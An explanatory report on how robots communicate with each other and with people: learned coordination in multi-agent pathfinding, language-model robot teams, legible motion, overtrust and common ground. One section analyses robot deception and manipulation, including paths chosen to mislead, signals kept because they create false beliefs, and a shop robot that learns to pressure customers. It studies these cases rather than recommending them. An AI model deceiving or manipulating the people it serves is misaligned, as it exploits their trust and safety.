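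The stretcher had a leader. Without a leader or a central controller, even two robots with perfect information can get stuck. Suppose they meet head-on in a corridor that is wide enough for one, with a single bay where a robot can step aside. Each can go or wait:

| | Red goes | Red waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue goes** | Collision | Blue passes first |
| **Blue waits** | Red passes first | Both stand still |

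Two robots can announce their plans and still fail to settle which one goes first. If both announce "going", both see the conflict and both may switch to "waiting". Then each sees that the other is waiting, and both go. The same thing sometimes happens when two people meet in a hallway.

Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, show that better training won't solve the problem if each robot makes its final choice independently. Suppose an expert lets blue pass first half the time and red the other half. Each robot then correctly learns that it should go half the time. But the chance that exactly one of them goes is only

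$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

In the expert's solutions, anyone who knows the blue robot's choice also knows the red robot's, so the two choices share one bit of mutual information. If the robots choose independently, their choices share none. Three earlier learned methods got about 50% of the joint choices right in this corridor, although the two robots could have used messages to tell each other everything about their surroundings.

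The method that Vyaltsev and colleagues propose has the robots exchange their choices while they are still making them. Each robot starts with a random leaning among five moves, which are to wait or to go up, down, left or right. It sends this leaning to its neighbours, together with some numbers whose meaning the network has learned. A neural network combines the neighbours' messages with what the robot can see and produces a probability for each move. The robot draws one move at random as a vote $y$ and shifts its leaning $z$ a quarter of the way towards it:

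$$z_{\text{new}} = 0.75\,z_{\text{old}} + 0.25\,e(y)$$

where $e(y)$ is the vote written in the same form as the leaning. After four rounds, each robot makes the move it now favours. If blue happens to lean towards going, red receives this and becomes more likely to vote for waiting, which then strengthens blue's leaning.

With four rounds, the robots made compatible choices 94.8% of the time, stood still in 2.2% of cases and collided in 3.0%. More rounds helped, even without further training. For comparison, though this example isn't in the paper, suppose two robots each toss a coin and exchange the results in each round. If the coins differ, the robot with heads goes and the other waits, and if they match, the robots toss again. The chance that they have settled who goes after $K$ rounds is $1 - 2^{-K}$.

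| Rounds | Learned method | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.7% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

So in the corridor, the learned method is about as good as tossing coins. A fixed rule, such as letting the robot with the lower serial number go first, would be better than either because it never fails with two robots. A learned method could be justified only in crowds, where the robot with priority may be blocked by others that have to move first.

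The robots also had help discovering the method. In training, the researchers replaced 80% of the votes with the expert's move. When they phased out these replacements completely, the robots went back to about 50%, which fits the earlier finding that signalling often fails to start when sender and receiver both have to change.

### The result from AIRI

The Russian outlet Nakanune.ru reported in *Роботы научились "договариваться" на ходу* that the Moscow institute AIRI had presented a method of this kind at the AI Journey 2026 conference. According to the article, the method solved 1,598 of 1,600 test tasks with obstacles and coordinated more than a million agents in simulation. This is almost certainly the same work as *Decentralized Master-Mind*, because the figures match and Alexey Skrynnik, who explained the method for AIRI, co-wrote that paper.

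The agents in these tests were points on a grid, and each had to reach its own destination. The 1,600 tasks came from 32 maps and involved between 32 and 8,000 agents. Vyaltsev and colleagues left out another map because no method in their comparison could solve it.

The headline figure reflects central collision checking as well as communication. In these tests, a central program with access to every agent's position checked all the proposed moves and changed those that would have caused a collision. Another learned method with the same kind of check solved 1,576 tasks, and a conventional search program solved 1,569. The million-agent test also used central checking. The whole simulation ran on one server with four graphics processors, without sending anything by radio, and took more than four hours on average.

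Tests without the central check are more informative. In a simulated warehouse with 192 agents, the new method succeeded in every trial, compared with 93.8% for the best rival method. On city maps with 256 agents, it succeeded in 92.2% of trials and the rival in 80.5%. The rival was the same group's earlier method, described in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues, 2026). Its agents also exchange messages over four rounds, but each then chooses its move independently. The new method also had extra training by trial and error, which may explain part of the gap. When two agents chose conflicting moves, the simulator cancelled them, so a collision only delayed the agents.

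Vyaltsev and colleagues also altered the messages. In mazes, removing the leanings sharply reduced success in large teams, while removing the rest of the message did little harm. Sending only the random starting leaning in every round was about as bad as sending none. The trained agents therefore depended on following how their neighbours' choices developed. As with the robots that searched for food, agents trained without these messages might have learned another way to succeed.

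Real robots would need to send little data. Each message contains 96 numbers, so at two bytes per number, four rounds take 768 bytes per move. The delay would matter more, because every robot has to wait for its neighbours in every round. If a round took 50 milliseconds, the robots would spend 200 milliseconds exchanging messages before each move, which is acceptable for a cart. Lost messages are more worrying. If blue's last message doesn't arrive, red may act on a tentative choice that blue has since abandoned, and the method has no way to distinguish tentative choices from final ones.

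### Robots that talk to each other

Language models let robots exchange plans in ordinary sentences. In *RoCo* (2023), Zhao Mandi, Shreeya Jain and Shuran Song gave each of several robot arms its own language model. The models discussed who should do what, then proposed a plan with rough paths for the arms. Conventional software checked whether the arms could reach their positions without colliding, which could catch a plan that sounded sensible but would have made two arms cross. If a check failed, the models received the reason in words and discussed the plan again. Most of the tests were simulated, and in the physical experiments a robot arm worked with a person.

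The same year, Hongxin Zhang and colleagues introduced CoELA in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*. Its agents had simulated bodies and worked together in simulated homes, fetching objects and doing chores. They told each other what they had found and suggested how to divide the work. Their conversations alone don't show whether talking made them more efficient.

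The ablation results don't support this. Removing the messages had little effect on the number of steps the agents needed, while removing their memory nearly doubled it. The messages may have told the partner only what it could already see or guess, or the partner may have ignored them. They may also have helped just enough to make up for the time communication took in these tests. Giving the partner a fluent message from a different task, as Zhang and Emu did with software agents, would help to separate these explanations.

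Fluent talk is therefore weak evidence of useful communication. A language model has learned from human conversation, so it will produce a plausible "I'll check the kitchen" whether or not its partner needs to hear it. But the result doesn't show that talking is useless, because an average can hide rare cases in which one message saves a lot of work, such as a warning about a locked door. The comparison with memory isn't quite fair, because the memory also held past conversations and what an agent knew about its partner. Removing it also removed some of the benefit of earlier messages.

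Natural-language messages may influence people more than they influence other agents. In a user study, participants trusted CoELA more when it communicated with them in natural language. If the same holds for robots that talk to each other, a supervisor who listens in could overestimate how well they are coordinating.

### Cars that describe what they see

The best argument for language is that it works between machines with little else in common. Cars from different makers have different sensors and software, so raw sensor data from one may be useless to another. *Neurosymbolic planning using natural language communication for cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Bhatt and Li, October 2026) describes UNCAP, a system in which simulated cars tell each other about things the others can't see. The paper's example message is "Vehicle merging from the right, about 15 meters away, moving quickly."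 At 69 characters, it is about the same size as a ROS 2 position message.

In UNCAP, each car first broadcasts its position and direction. The other cars use this to select only the neighbours that are close and likely to affect their path. The selected neighbours send descriptions of the scene, each with a confidence level, which UNCAP adjusts to reflect how often such descriptions are right. The receiving car then gives more weight to messages that reduce its uncertainty about the scene. Finally, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, decides whether the car should merge, wait or yield.

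A message can reduce uncertainty even when it is wrong. If a nearby car reports an empty road with high confidence, the receiving car becomes more certain that the road is empty, whether or not it is. Adjusting confidence levels protects against ordinary mistakes like those that occurred when the system was set up, but not against new conditions or a sender that lies. Guarding against these would require checking who sent a message and whether it fits other evidence.

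The example sentence is also ambiguous. For two cars that face each other, "from the right" means opposite directions, and "about 15 meters away" could be measured from the speaker, the listener or the junction. A driver would work this out from the situation, and a vision-language model often will too, but a position message avoids the ambiguity by specifying its frame of reference. The warning could also come too late. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 15 metres in about 1.1 seconds, so if writing, sending and interpreting the sentence took a second, the warning would arrive at almost the same time as the car.

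UNCAP's cars share observations and then decide separately. In an earlier paper by Jiaxun Cui and colleagues, *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play* (2025), simulated vehicles also used language to coordinate their next moves, for example to avoid an imminent collision. After each attempt, the language models discussed what had happened and how to do better. This made their later messages more effective than those of a model that hadn't practiced this way, which suggests that general fluency isn't enough for coordinating in traffic.

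### Gemini Robotics ER 2

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a model that brings this kind of exchange to physical robots. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans tasks and communicates, while a separate vision-language-action model moves the robot (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a demonstration in which the humanoid Apollo 2 works with the Franka F3 Duo, a robot with two arms. It describes the robots as communicating through "a shared semantic understanding", a phrase too vague to explain how they do so.

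According to Google's developer page *Robotics with streaming*, several robots can exchange the state of a task and hand each other parts of it through a shared session with the model. Google's *透過串流功能使用機器人*, a Chinese-language guide, includes a function called "send_message". The model chooses a text and a recipient, which can be the user or another robot, such as "duo". The function speaks the text aloud and then delivers it. This lets people nearby hear what one robot asks of another, but it can delay the message. If delivery waits until the speech ends, a ten-word sentence spoken at an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute arrives four seconds later than it would without speech.

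Google DeepMind published no success rates for cooperation between robots. Hansen and Xu do report how well the model judges a task from video, and a message such as "I've finished" can't be more accurate than the judgement behind it. The model sorted video frames into five levels of progress correctly 57.4% of the time. It did better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds.

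An error of a second hardly matters when Apollo tells the Duo that a table is clear, but in a handover the Duo might drop a glass because Apollo reported too early that it was holding it. The Duo should release the glass only when its own sensors register that Apollo has taken the weight, and treat the message as a sign that this is about to happen. Google DeepMind's documentation for its model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for work where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or damage to property.

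## How robots and people understand each other

When a robot hands a glass to a person rather than to another robot, the two share no message format. The robot has to infer what the person wants from their words, hands and gaze, and the person has to infer what the robot is about to do from its speech and movements. Either can misread the other, and some of these mistakes are dangerous because people tend to trust robots more than the robots' abilities justify.

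### "Put that over there"

Researchers first used a screen to study orders that combine speech with pointing. *Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes a room at MIT where a seated user moved coloured shapes around a wall-sized display by talking and pointing. The speech recogniser had a vocabulary of 120 words and accepted up to five per sentence. A magnetic sensor on the user's wrist tracked where he was pointing. The computer read the sensor when he said "that" or "there", so he could move a shape without knowing what it was called.

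A robot in a workshop has a harder job. Suppose a worker points at a box on a bench, then towards some shelves, and says "put that over there". The robot has to get through four steps:

1. It notices that she is talking to it and turns the sound into words.
2. It finds the box and the spot she means.
3. It checks that it can carry out the order and has permission to.
4. It acts, or asks her a question.

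In the first step, a robot can miss an order or respond to speech meant for someone else. Khalastchi (2026) recalls in *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* that Alice, an office robot on wheels, might answer "Hi! How can I help?" when people nearby were only talking about it.

If the robot misjudges the direction she is pointing by 5 degrees, its estimate will be off by 26 centimetres at a distance of 3 metres, which may be enough to make it select the box next to the right one. By the time the software has recognised the word "that", her hand may already be moving towards the shelves, so the robot has to remember where she was pointing when she said it.

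Other cues can help. Nguyen and colleagues describe a system that combined the direction of a person's head and hand with the hand's movement to predict which object the person was reaching for. The combination improved accuracy by 85% over the best single cue. Knowing what the worker can see also helps, because she is unlikely to mean a box hidden behind a pillar. This is harder to estimate. In another study in the survey, a system's estimates of what people knew about a scene agreed with their own answers only about 55–75% of the time.

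Language models can be poor at judging what a robot's body can do. Nguyen and colleagues report that in RoCo, where language models planned for robot arms, GPT-4 misjudged its arm's reach about a third of the time. That is a good reason to have conventional software check what the arm can reach.

Alice's developers gave the robot a list of approved actions. A language model matched free-form speech, such as "Do you know Bob's whereabouts?", to an existing template for finding a person, and the robot could decline a request that fitted no template. The software stored these matches to save time, so a wrong match could recur. The list still limited what a strange request could make the robot do. When the developers asked ChatGPT, with no robot attached, for a plan to "ram Bob", it produced a plausible sequence of approaching him and driving.

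### Common ground

Whether the robot should act or ask depends on what it and the worker can both take for granted. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and believe they share. Saying something isn't enough to add it to the common ground. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence that they understood. The exchange is complete when both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose.

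Clark and Brennan distinguish four states a listener can be in. A robot can fail the worker in any of them:

| State of the listener | What could go wrong | What the worker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't notice | The robot filters out her voice as background noise | Nothing happens |
| Noticed, but misheard | It hears "cut that over there" | It asks her to repeat, or starts something strange |
| Heard, but didn't understand | It takes "that" to mean the next box along | It reaches for the wrong box |
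| Understood | It can't reach the shelf | Nothing, unless it tells her |

Understanding is the end of the scale, but an order also requires the listener to be able to carry it out.

Picking the wrong box is the most troublesome case, because the robot has no sign that it has misunderstood and so no reason to ask. People guard against this kind of mistake by looking for positive evidence of understanding. Clark and Brennan describe three common forms: acknowledgements such as "uh huh", a fitting next turn in the conversation, and continued attention. An acknowledgement from a robot is weak evidence, since a program can play "okay" after any sound. A question such as "The blue box, on the top shelf?" is much stronger evidence, because a robot that had picked the wrong box would probably describe the wrong box. Bolt's display gave similar evidence. A shape lost some of its colour as soon as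 the user addressed it, so he could see which one the computer had selected.

A robot that checked every order this way would soon annoy everyone. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to keep the combined effort of speaker and listener low, and a simple rule expresses the trade-off. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot has misunderstood, $L$ the cost of the resulting mistake and $q$ the cost of a question. If the answer always settles the matter, the robot should ask when

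$$pL > q$$

If the robot has a 10% chance of being wrong and putting the wrong box back takes 60 seconds, acting without asking loses 6 seconds on average, so a 4-second question is worth asking. At 5%, the average loss is only 3 seconds, so it isn't. If the box is full of glass bottles, even a 1% chance could justify the question. The robot needs a realistic estimate of $p$, its chance of being wrong, and this is difficult to get.

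*Put-that-there* (Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen) describes a system that asked the user about ambiguous input, on the assumption that speech recognition would never be perfect. Recognition has improved enormously since then, but even a perfect transcript of "put that over there" doesn't identify which object to move or where to put it.

Some robots can ask questions but act without asking. Khalastchi examined the published program of a social robot that goes to a bathroom to remind someone to take medication. A closed door makes the robot take a detour, and the person may already have taken the medication by the time it arrives. The public code includes an action for asking questions, but in the published plan the robot delivers the reminder without checking whether it is still needed. Khalastchi doesn't claim that this harmed anyone, and the program on the actual robot may have been different.

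### Speech, lights, gaze and timing

A robot can tell people almost anything in words, but speech is slow and everyone in earshot has to listen to it. A light is faster and works in a noisy room, but people have to learn what it means. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* suggests colour patterns and quiet chirps, like those at pedestrian crossings, for robots on urgent errands. It is an opinion piece and reports no tests. It also raises the problem that a logistics company could program its robots to exaggerate their priority.

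Gaze requires less learning because people already follow each other's eyes. In a 2014 study, AJung Moon and colleagues had a PR2 robot hand water bottles to 102 people, who reached for the bottle sooner when the robot turned its head towards where the handover would happen. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that touching an object or holding it up is a particularly effective way for a robot to show which one it means.

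These channels can also interfere with each other. Alice once invited a man to play a game, and he said "Maybe later." The robot was supposed to reply "No worries, it's all good" and then turn away. But the language model needed time to compose the reply, and the developers had let speech and movement run separately to avoid an awkward wait. Alice turned its shoulder to him, stopped, spoke, paused again and drove off. It seemed to be sulking, although every component had worked as programmed. Khalastchi's remedy is to specify the order of actions, for example by having the robot start speaking before it turns.

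On another occasion, a host asked Alice to let him know when a visitor arrived. About 90 seconds after the two men met, while they were talking, Alice drove up and announced the visitor. The message was accurate but gave the host no new information, because the robot had kept track of his request but not of what he had since learned. Khalastchi recommends storing the purpose of a message with it and checking just before delivery whether that purpose still applies. The robot could still misjudge this, because the host might have wanted a formal announcement.

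These are an engineer's recollections of one project and don't indicate how common such failures are. They are useful because the developers could trace the failures to particular design choices. The same fault would matter more if a robot swung a load before its spoken warning began.

### The mathematics of legible motion

People interpret a robot's movements whether or not anyone designed them to be informative. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that are easy to confuse. A movement is predictable if it matches what people expect when they already know the goal. It is legible if people who don't know the goal can work it out early. For a path $\xi$ towards a goal $G$, the two aims are

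$$\text{predictable: } \max_{\xi} P(\xi \mid G) \qquad \text{legible: } \max_{\xi} \frac{\int P(G \mid \xi_{0\to t})\, f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

where $\xi_{0\to t}$ is the part of the path that the observer has seen by time $t$, and $f(t)$ gives more weight to the early part, when a hint is most useful.

To compute these probabilities, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect robots to move efficiently. Each path has a cost $C$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{-C}$, so the most predictable path is the cheapest one. Let $V_G(X)$ be the cost of the cheapest path from point $X$ to goal $G$. When the hand has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer's probability for $G$ is approximately

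$$P(G \mid S \to Q) = \frac{P(G)\,e^{V_G(S)-V_G(Q)}}{\sum_{G'} P(G')\,e^{V_{G'}(S)-V_{G'}(Q)}}$$

A goal therefore becomes more probable as the movement reduces the remaining cost of reaching it, compared with the other goals.

Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with positions in centimetres. One cup stands at (−10, 50) and another at (10, 50), and the robot's target is the one on the right. For simple arithmetic, each 5 centimetres of path has a cost of 1, although Dragan and Srinivasa's examples use squared speed. Both cups are equally far from the start and, at first, equally likely to be the target.

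On the straight path, the hand passes through (4, 20). From there it is 33.1 centimetres to the left cup and 30.6 to the right one. The difference of 2.5 centimetres is worth 0.5 in cost, so the probability of the right cup is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.62$$

If the hand swings out to the right and passes through (12, 20) instead, the distances are 37.2 and 30.1 centimetres, and the probability rises to 0.81.

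| The hand passes through | Probability of the right cup | Total path |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 20), straight | 62% | 51.0 cm |
| (12, 20), slight detour | 81% | 53.4 cm |
| (60, 20), huge detour | 97% | 121.6 cm |

The observer therefore learns a lot from the 2.4 extra centimetres. On the straight path, she wouldn't be 81% sure until the hand had covered more than two thirds of the distance.

The model fails in the last row. It assumes that the robot must be reaching for one of the two cups, so it treats any movement away from the left cup as evidence for the right one. A real observer who saw the hand swing 60 centimetres to the side would suspect that the robot was malfunctioning or doing something else. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that exaggeration helped people only up to a point, beyond which they became significantly less confident about what the robot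 intended. Their planner therefore limits how inefficient a path may be.

Exaggeration also doesn't help when the robot is reaching for the middle of three cups, because leaning either way suggests the wrong cup. Near an obstacle, it can conflict with safety. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the planner moved the path closer to an obstacle than people would expect, to make the goal clearer. If the obstacle might be somebody's arm, the robot needs to keep a minimum distance, even if a closer path would be more legible.

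### Legible motion in shared tasks

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested legible and predictable motion with 18 people who prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When two cups stood close together, legible motion cut the time people needed to infer the goal by 33% compared with predictable motion. When the cups were far apart, it made no difference, because the direct path already made the goal clear.

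The benefit for the whole task was smaller. Total time fell slightly, but the difference could have been chance. Some participants guessed the right cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible version, but safety ratings were the same for both, so knowing where an arm is going doesn't necessarily make people feel safer next to it. However, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion improved perceived safety, comfort and trust, so the effect may depend on the robot and the task.

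Legible motion can also show a person how the robot has understood her. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people and a robot shared control of its movement while the robot inferred which goal the person had in mind. Exaggerated motion made this inference visible, so a person could correct a wrong guess before the robot arrived. People rated the control 62% more intuitive and put in 27% less effort, although the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). Ratings of intuitiveness and collaboration were closely correlated, but this is too little evidence for the study's conclusion that intuitiveness is the main driver of good collaboration. The same people gave both ratings, and someone who liked the robot may simply have scored it highly on everything.

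### Deciding when a hazard is worth announcing

If a robot patrolling a building raises the alarm over every knife it sees, people will stop listening, even when a knife is somewhere dangerous, such as a corridor. In *See Something, Say Something*, Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a mobile robot that judges each hazard by its surroundings. One model describes the camera image in words. GPT-4 uses the description to estimate how dangerous the situation is, how urgent it is and who could deal with it, then gives a risk score from 0 to 10. At 4 or below, the robot speaks calmly to people nearby. At 5 or above, it sounds an alarm and also notifies someone elsewhere.

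Oza and colleagues ran the robot more than 60 times in corridors and a kitchen, with scenes that included knives, a toy gun, rubbish and a person lying on the floor. The robot identified hazards correctly 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a version that judged objects without context and always treated a knife as dangerous. That version was easy to beat, and they acknowledge that a simple list of locations, rating kitchens as low risk and corridors as high, would have been a fairer comparison.

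They also report that the robot followed its alarm rule in every run. This only means that the alarm matched the score, which could still be wrong. The robot was also slow, taking about 12 seconds on average to speak, mostly because it had to wait for models in the cloud. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 17 metres in that time and could be well past the knife. A faster model needed about 5 seconds but was worse at telling a toy gun from a real one. One solution would be for the robot to give a short warning immediately, then explain or correct it.

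The user study's scores of 82% for trust and 85% for understanding look encouraging, but the paper doesn't give the number of participants or a trust score for the simpler robot. The participants only watched and didn't have to respond to any hazard. Trust is also a doubtful measure of success for a robot that is wrong about one hazard in five, because some people will trust it when it is wrong.

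### When people trust a robot too much

Trust is excessive when someone relies on a robot more than its performance justifies. Paul Robinette and colleagues demonstrated this in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot guided each participant to a room, but guided half of them badly. Then the researchers released artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

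Laboratory studies may overstate the problem, because participants can assume that nobody will let them come to harm. Dragan and colleagues suspected this in the tea study, where most people worked calmly beside an arm that moved erratically. In 2017, Serena Booth and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by testing people who did not know they were in an experiment. Their robot stood outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people on their own did so, but 16 of 21 did when the robot posed as a food delivery service. Eight people had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and seven of them helped it anyway. These numbers are small.

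In a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, people identified enemies and civilians in a simulation, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's answers were random, but when it disagreed, people changed their minds most of the time, and their accuracy fell substantially. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, although people trusted the most human-like of several virtual robots slightly more than the least human-like.

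Fluent speech probably adds to this. A person who talks knowledgeably about lifting a heavy box has often lifted one. In a robot like those that run Gemini Robotics ER 2, one model talks and another moves the arms, so people can't tell much about how well it grips from how well it talks. A robot could reduce the risk by mentioning its limits when they matter, such as telling a worker that it has never lifted a box this heavy. Khalastchi suggests that a robot begin an uncertain answer with "I believe" and offer to check. This only works if the robot uses the phrase more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

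### Persuasion

A robot can also influence people who haven't overestimated its competence. In a 2021 study by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat, a robot tried to get people to change their answers in difficult tests of attention and memory. It was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority, and when it offered rewards than when it threatened penalties. A ban on robots that give orders therefore wouldn't cover some of the most effective ways robots influence people.

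Robots that adapt to individuals could learn to put pressure on them without anyone having decided that they should. Alice's software could adjust how often it used different expressions with each person, depending on whether that person smiled or praised it. This is harmless if the aim is to find gestures that people like. But if a shop robot used the same method and counted each purchase as success, it would gradually find the tone and expressions that got a particular customer to buy. The company would have to look at what the robot learns from to notice the problem, since a transcript might look friendly and every sentence in it might be true.

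### When a false impression is deception

One participant in the tea study complained that the robot had "tricked me". The robot's planner searched only for a path that avoided collisions and had no representation of an observer. But the researchers had generated several such paths and chosen the least legible one, to study how accidentally misleading motion affects cooperation. Whether this was deception depends on whether we are judging the planner or the researchers who used it.

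The working definition of communication suggests that a false impression is deception if the feature that causes it exists, through design, training or selection, because it makes people believe something false. A path is therefore deceptive if a planner chooses it to suggest the wrong cup, but not if it misleads by accident. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the mathematics of legibility to paths chosen to mislead. In the example with two cups, a detour through (−12, 20) would make an observer 81% sure that the robot's goal was the cup on the left.

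A signal that misleads by accident can later become deceptive. Suppose a company's robot nods after every sentence, and the company discovers that customers take the nod as proof that the robot has understood them. If the company keeps the nod because customers like feeling understood, the nod exists partly because of their false belief. Training could have the same result without anyone noticing, as it did with the robots whose lights evolved to lead others away from food.

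Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey argued in 2021 that the effect of a robot's deception matters more than the intention behind it. A lonely man who believes that a robot cares about him may neglect his friends, whether or not anyone meant him to believe it. They make a good point about prevention, because designers should look for harmful false beliefs of every origin. But if every false belief counted as deception, a robot would deceive a child who thought there was a person inside it, and calling something deception would no longer help to decide who is to blame.

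In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), John Danaher distinguished three kinds of false impression a robot can give. It can mislead people about the outside world, seem to have a feeling or ability that it lacks, or hide an ability that it has. He considered hiding an ability the most serious and called it betrayal, but argued that apparent feelings aren't best understood as deception. In 2024, Andres Rosero and colleagues asked 498 people to judge examples of all three. Participants disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a visitor, and were most accepting of a care robot that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease a comforting lie about her dead husband.

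Danaher is probably too lenient about apparent abilities. When a humanoid turns its face towards a worker, she is likely to assume it has noticed her. If its cameras point elsewhere, or if it is tracking only the box it carries, she may step in front of it. A false impression that a robot is paying attention is more likely to lead to injury than a false impression that it is happy.

### Human-like speech and appearance

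The best argument for human-like robots is that people already know how to interpret their behaviour. People can understand a turned head or an outstretched hand without instructions, and can talk to a robot they have never seen before. Speech is especially useful when the robot needs to ask a clarifying question, such as "Which box?", which would be hard to express with a coloured light. Speech also keeps people's hands and eyes free.

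When a robot has some human abilities, people expect the rest too. If it can discuss anything, they may give it orders that its arms can't carry out, and if it has a face, they may assume it sees what a person in its place would see. A human shape doesn't guarantee trust either. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which participants trusted a robot arm more than a humanoid. Khalastchi's consortium deliberately used robots without a human form, and people still read their gestures easily, sometimes too easily in Alice's case.

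A robot can speak without sounding human. In 2025, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed that talking machines should run their voices through a ring modulator, the device used for many robot voices in old films. The effect would continually remind listeners that they were talking to a machine, which a single legally required announcement can't do. Listeners might still overestimate the machine, as Robinette's participants did even though they could see they were following a robot.

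A robot's signals most need to be accurate when people rely on them for their safety. A robot should turn its head towards someone only when it has detected her, and say "okay" only when it has identified what she wants and checked that it can do it. A manufacturer could test both signals by asking people who have never encountered the robot what they think it has noticed, then comparing their answers with its sensor data.

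## How errors and false messages spread among robots

When robots act on each other's messages, one error can affect a whole fleet, whereas a single robot that misreads a person usually endangers only the people near it. Nguyen and colleagues identify three risks that a network adds to those of a single robot. Information can go stale, meaning it was true when one robot sent it but is no longer true when another uses it. Many robots can fail together because they rely on the same source. And an error or a harmful instruction can spread from one robot to others through what they share. Attackers can exploit all three, but each can also cause harm without an attacker.

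### Stale information

If a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and its partner acts on a position that is 200 milliseconds old, the robot will be 0.3 metres from where the partner expects it, unless the partner corrects for the delay. In a narrow aisle, that could be enough for a collision.

Network delay is only part of the problem. If a robot measures its position every 200 milliseconds and each message takes 50 milliseconds to arrive, the latest position its partner has will be between 50 and 250 milliseconds old. Sending more often helps only until messages have to queue. In *Real-time status: How often should one update?* (2012), Sanjit Kaul and colleagues analysed a channel that handles messages in order of arrival. If messages arrive at random and take a random time to transmit, with an average of $S$, the average age of the receiver's information is

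$$S\left(1+\frac{1}{\rho}+\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the time that the channel is busy. If a message takes 20 milliseconds on average, the formula gives these values:

| Messages per second | Channel busy | Average age | Distance covered at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 220 ms | 0.33 m |
| 26 | 52% | 70 ms | 0.10 m |
| 45 | 90% | 204 ms | 0.31 m |

At 45 messages a second, new positions wait behind old ones, so the receiver's information is almost as poor as at 5 messages a second. A sender can avoid this by discarding any queued position once it has a newer one.

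The network can also shorten the delay. In the radio experiment with up to 16 simulated humanoids, robots fell when they had to request permission before transmitting. When the network forecast each robot's traffic and granted permission in advance, the delay was cut by up to half and the robots hardly ever fell.

Another safeguard is to give each message an expiry time. If a receiver can tolerate an error of 0.3 metres and the sender moves at 1.5 metres per second, a position should expire after 0.2 seconds. A report that a pallet is blocking an aisle might stay valid for an hour. The receiver also needs a rule for what to do after a message expires. Deleting the other robot from the map would be dangerous, because it may still be nearby. If its top speed is 1.5 metres per second, the receiver should plan for it to be anywhere within 3 metres of its last known position after two seconds.

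An expiry time can't protect against an event that makes a message false before it expires. Suppose a humanoid announces its path for the next ten seconds and stumbles a tenth of a second later. The message is still recent and unexpired, but it is wrong. The humanoid should cancel the announcement, but its partner also needs to watch for the stumble, because the cancellation may arrive late or not at all.

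### Late steps and falling humanoids

How much delay a robot can tolerate depends on how quickly the situation becomes dangerous. In the simulated carrying task described earlier, the follower had about 0.72 seconds to take its next step but started walking after about 1.3 seconds, and the leader fell. Wu and colleagues derived the limit from a simple model in which the follower's hands behave like a spring. When the leader has moved the object by a distance $x$, the spring pulls with a force of $kx$ at the height of the object, $z$. The robot stays upright as long as

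$$k\,x\,z < M\,g\,p$$

where $M$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $p$ is how far the robot's point of support can shift before it reaches the edge of the foot. With $M = 54$ kg, $p = 0.13$ m, $z = 0.96$ m and $k = 1{,}000$ N/m, the object can move about 7.2 centimetres. A leader moving at 0.1 metres per second covers that distance in 0.72 seconds. After 1.3 seconds, the object would have moved 13 centimetres and the force would be 130 newtons, while the robots could withstand only about 72.

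The follower in this simulation sensed the leader's movement through forces at its hands, so a network failure didn't cause the fall, but a late radio message could cause the same problem. Wu and colleagues had turned off the control that let the follower's arms give way, which made this kind of cooperation look worse than it was in the earlier experiment with physical robots. By their formula, halving either the arms' stiffness or the leader's speed would extend the limit to 1.43 seconds, slightly longer than the follower's delay, though softer arms might also make the follower react later.

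With the central controller described earlier, the simulated robots moved at the same time and stayed upright at a speed that had previously toppled the leader. Konno (2017) reported in *Cooperative Object Transportation by Multiple Humanoid Robots* that the method also worked with two physical humanoids.

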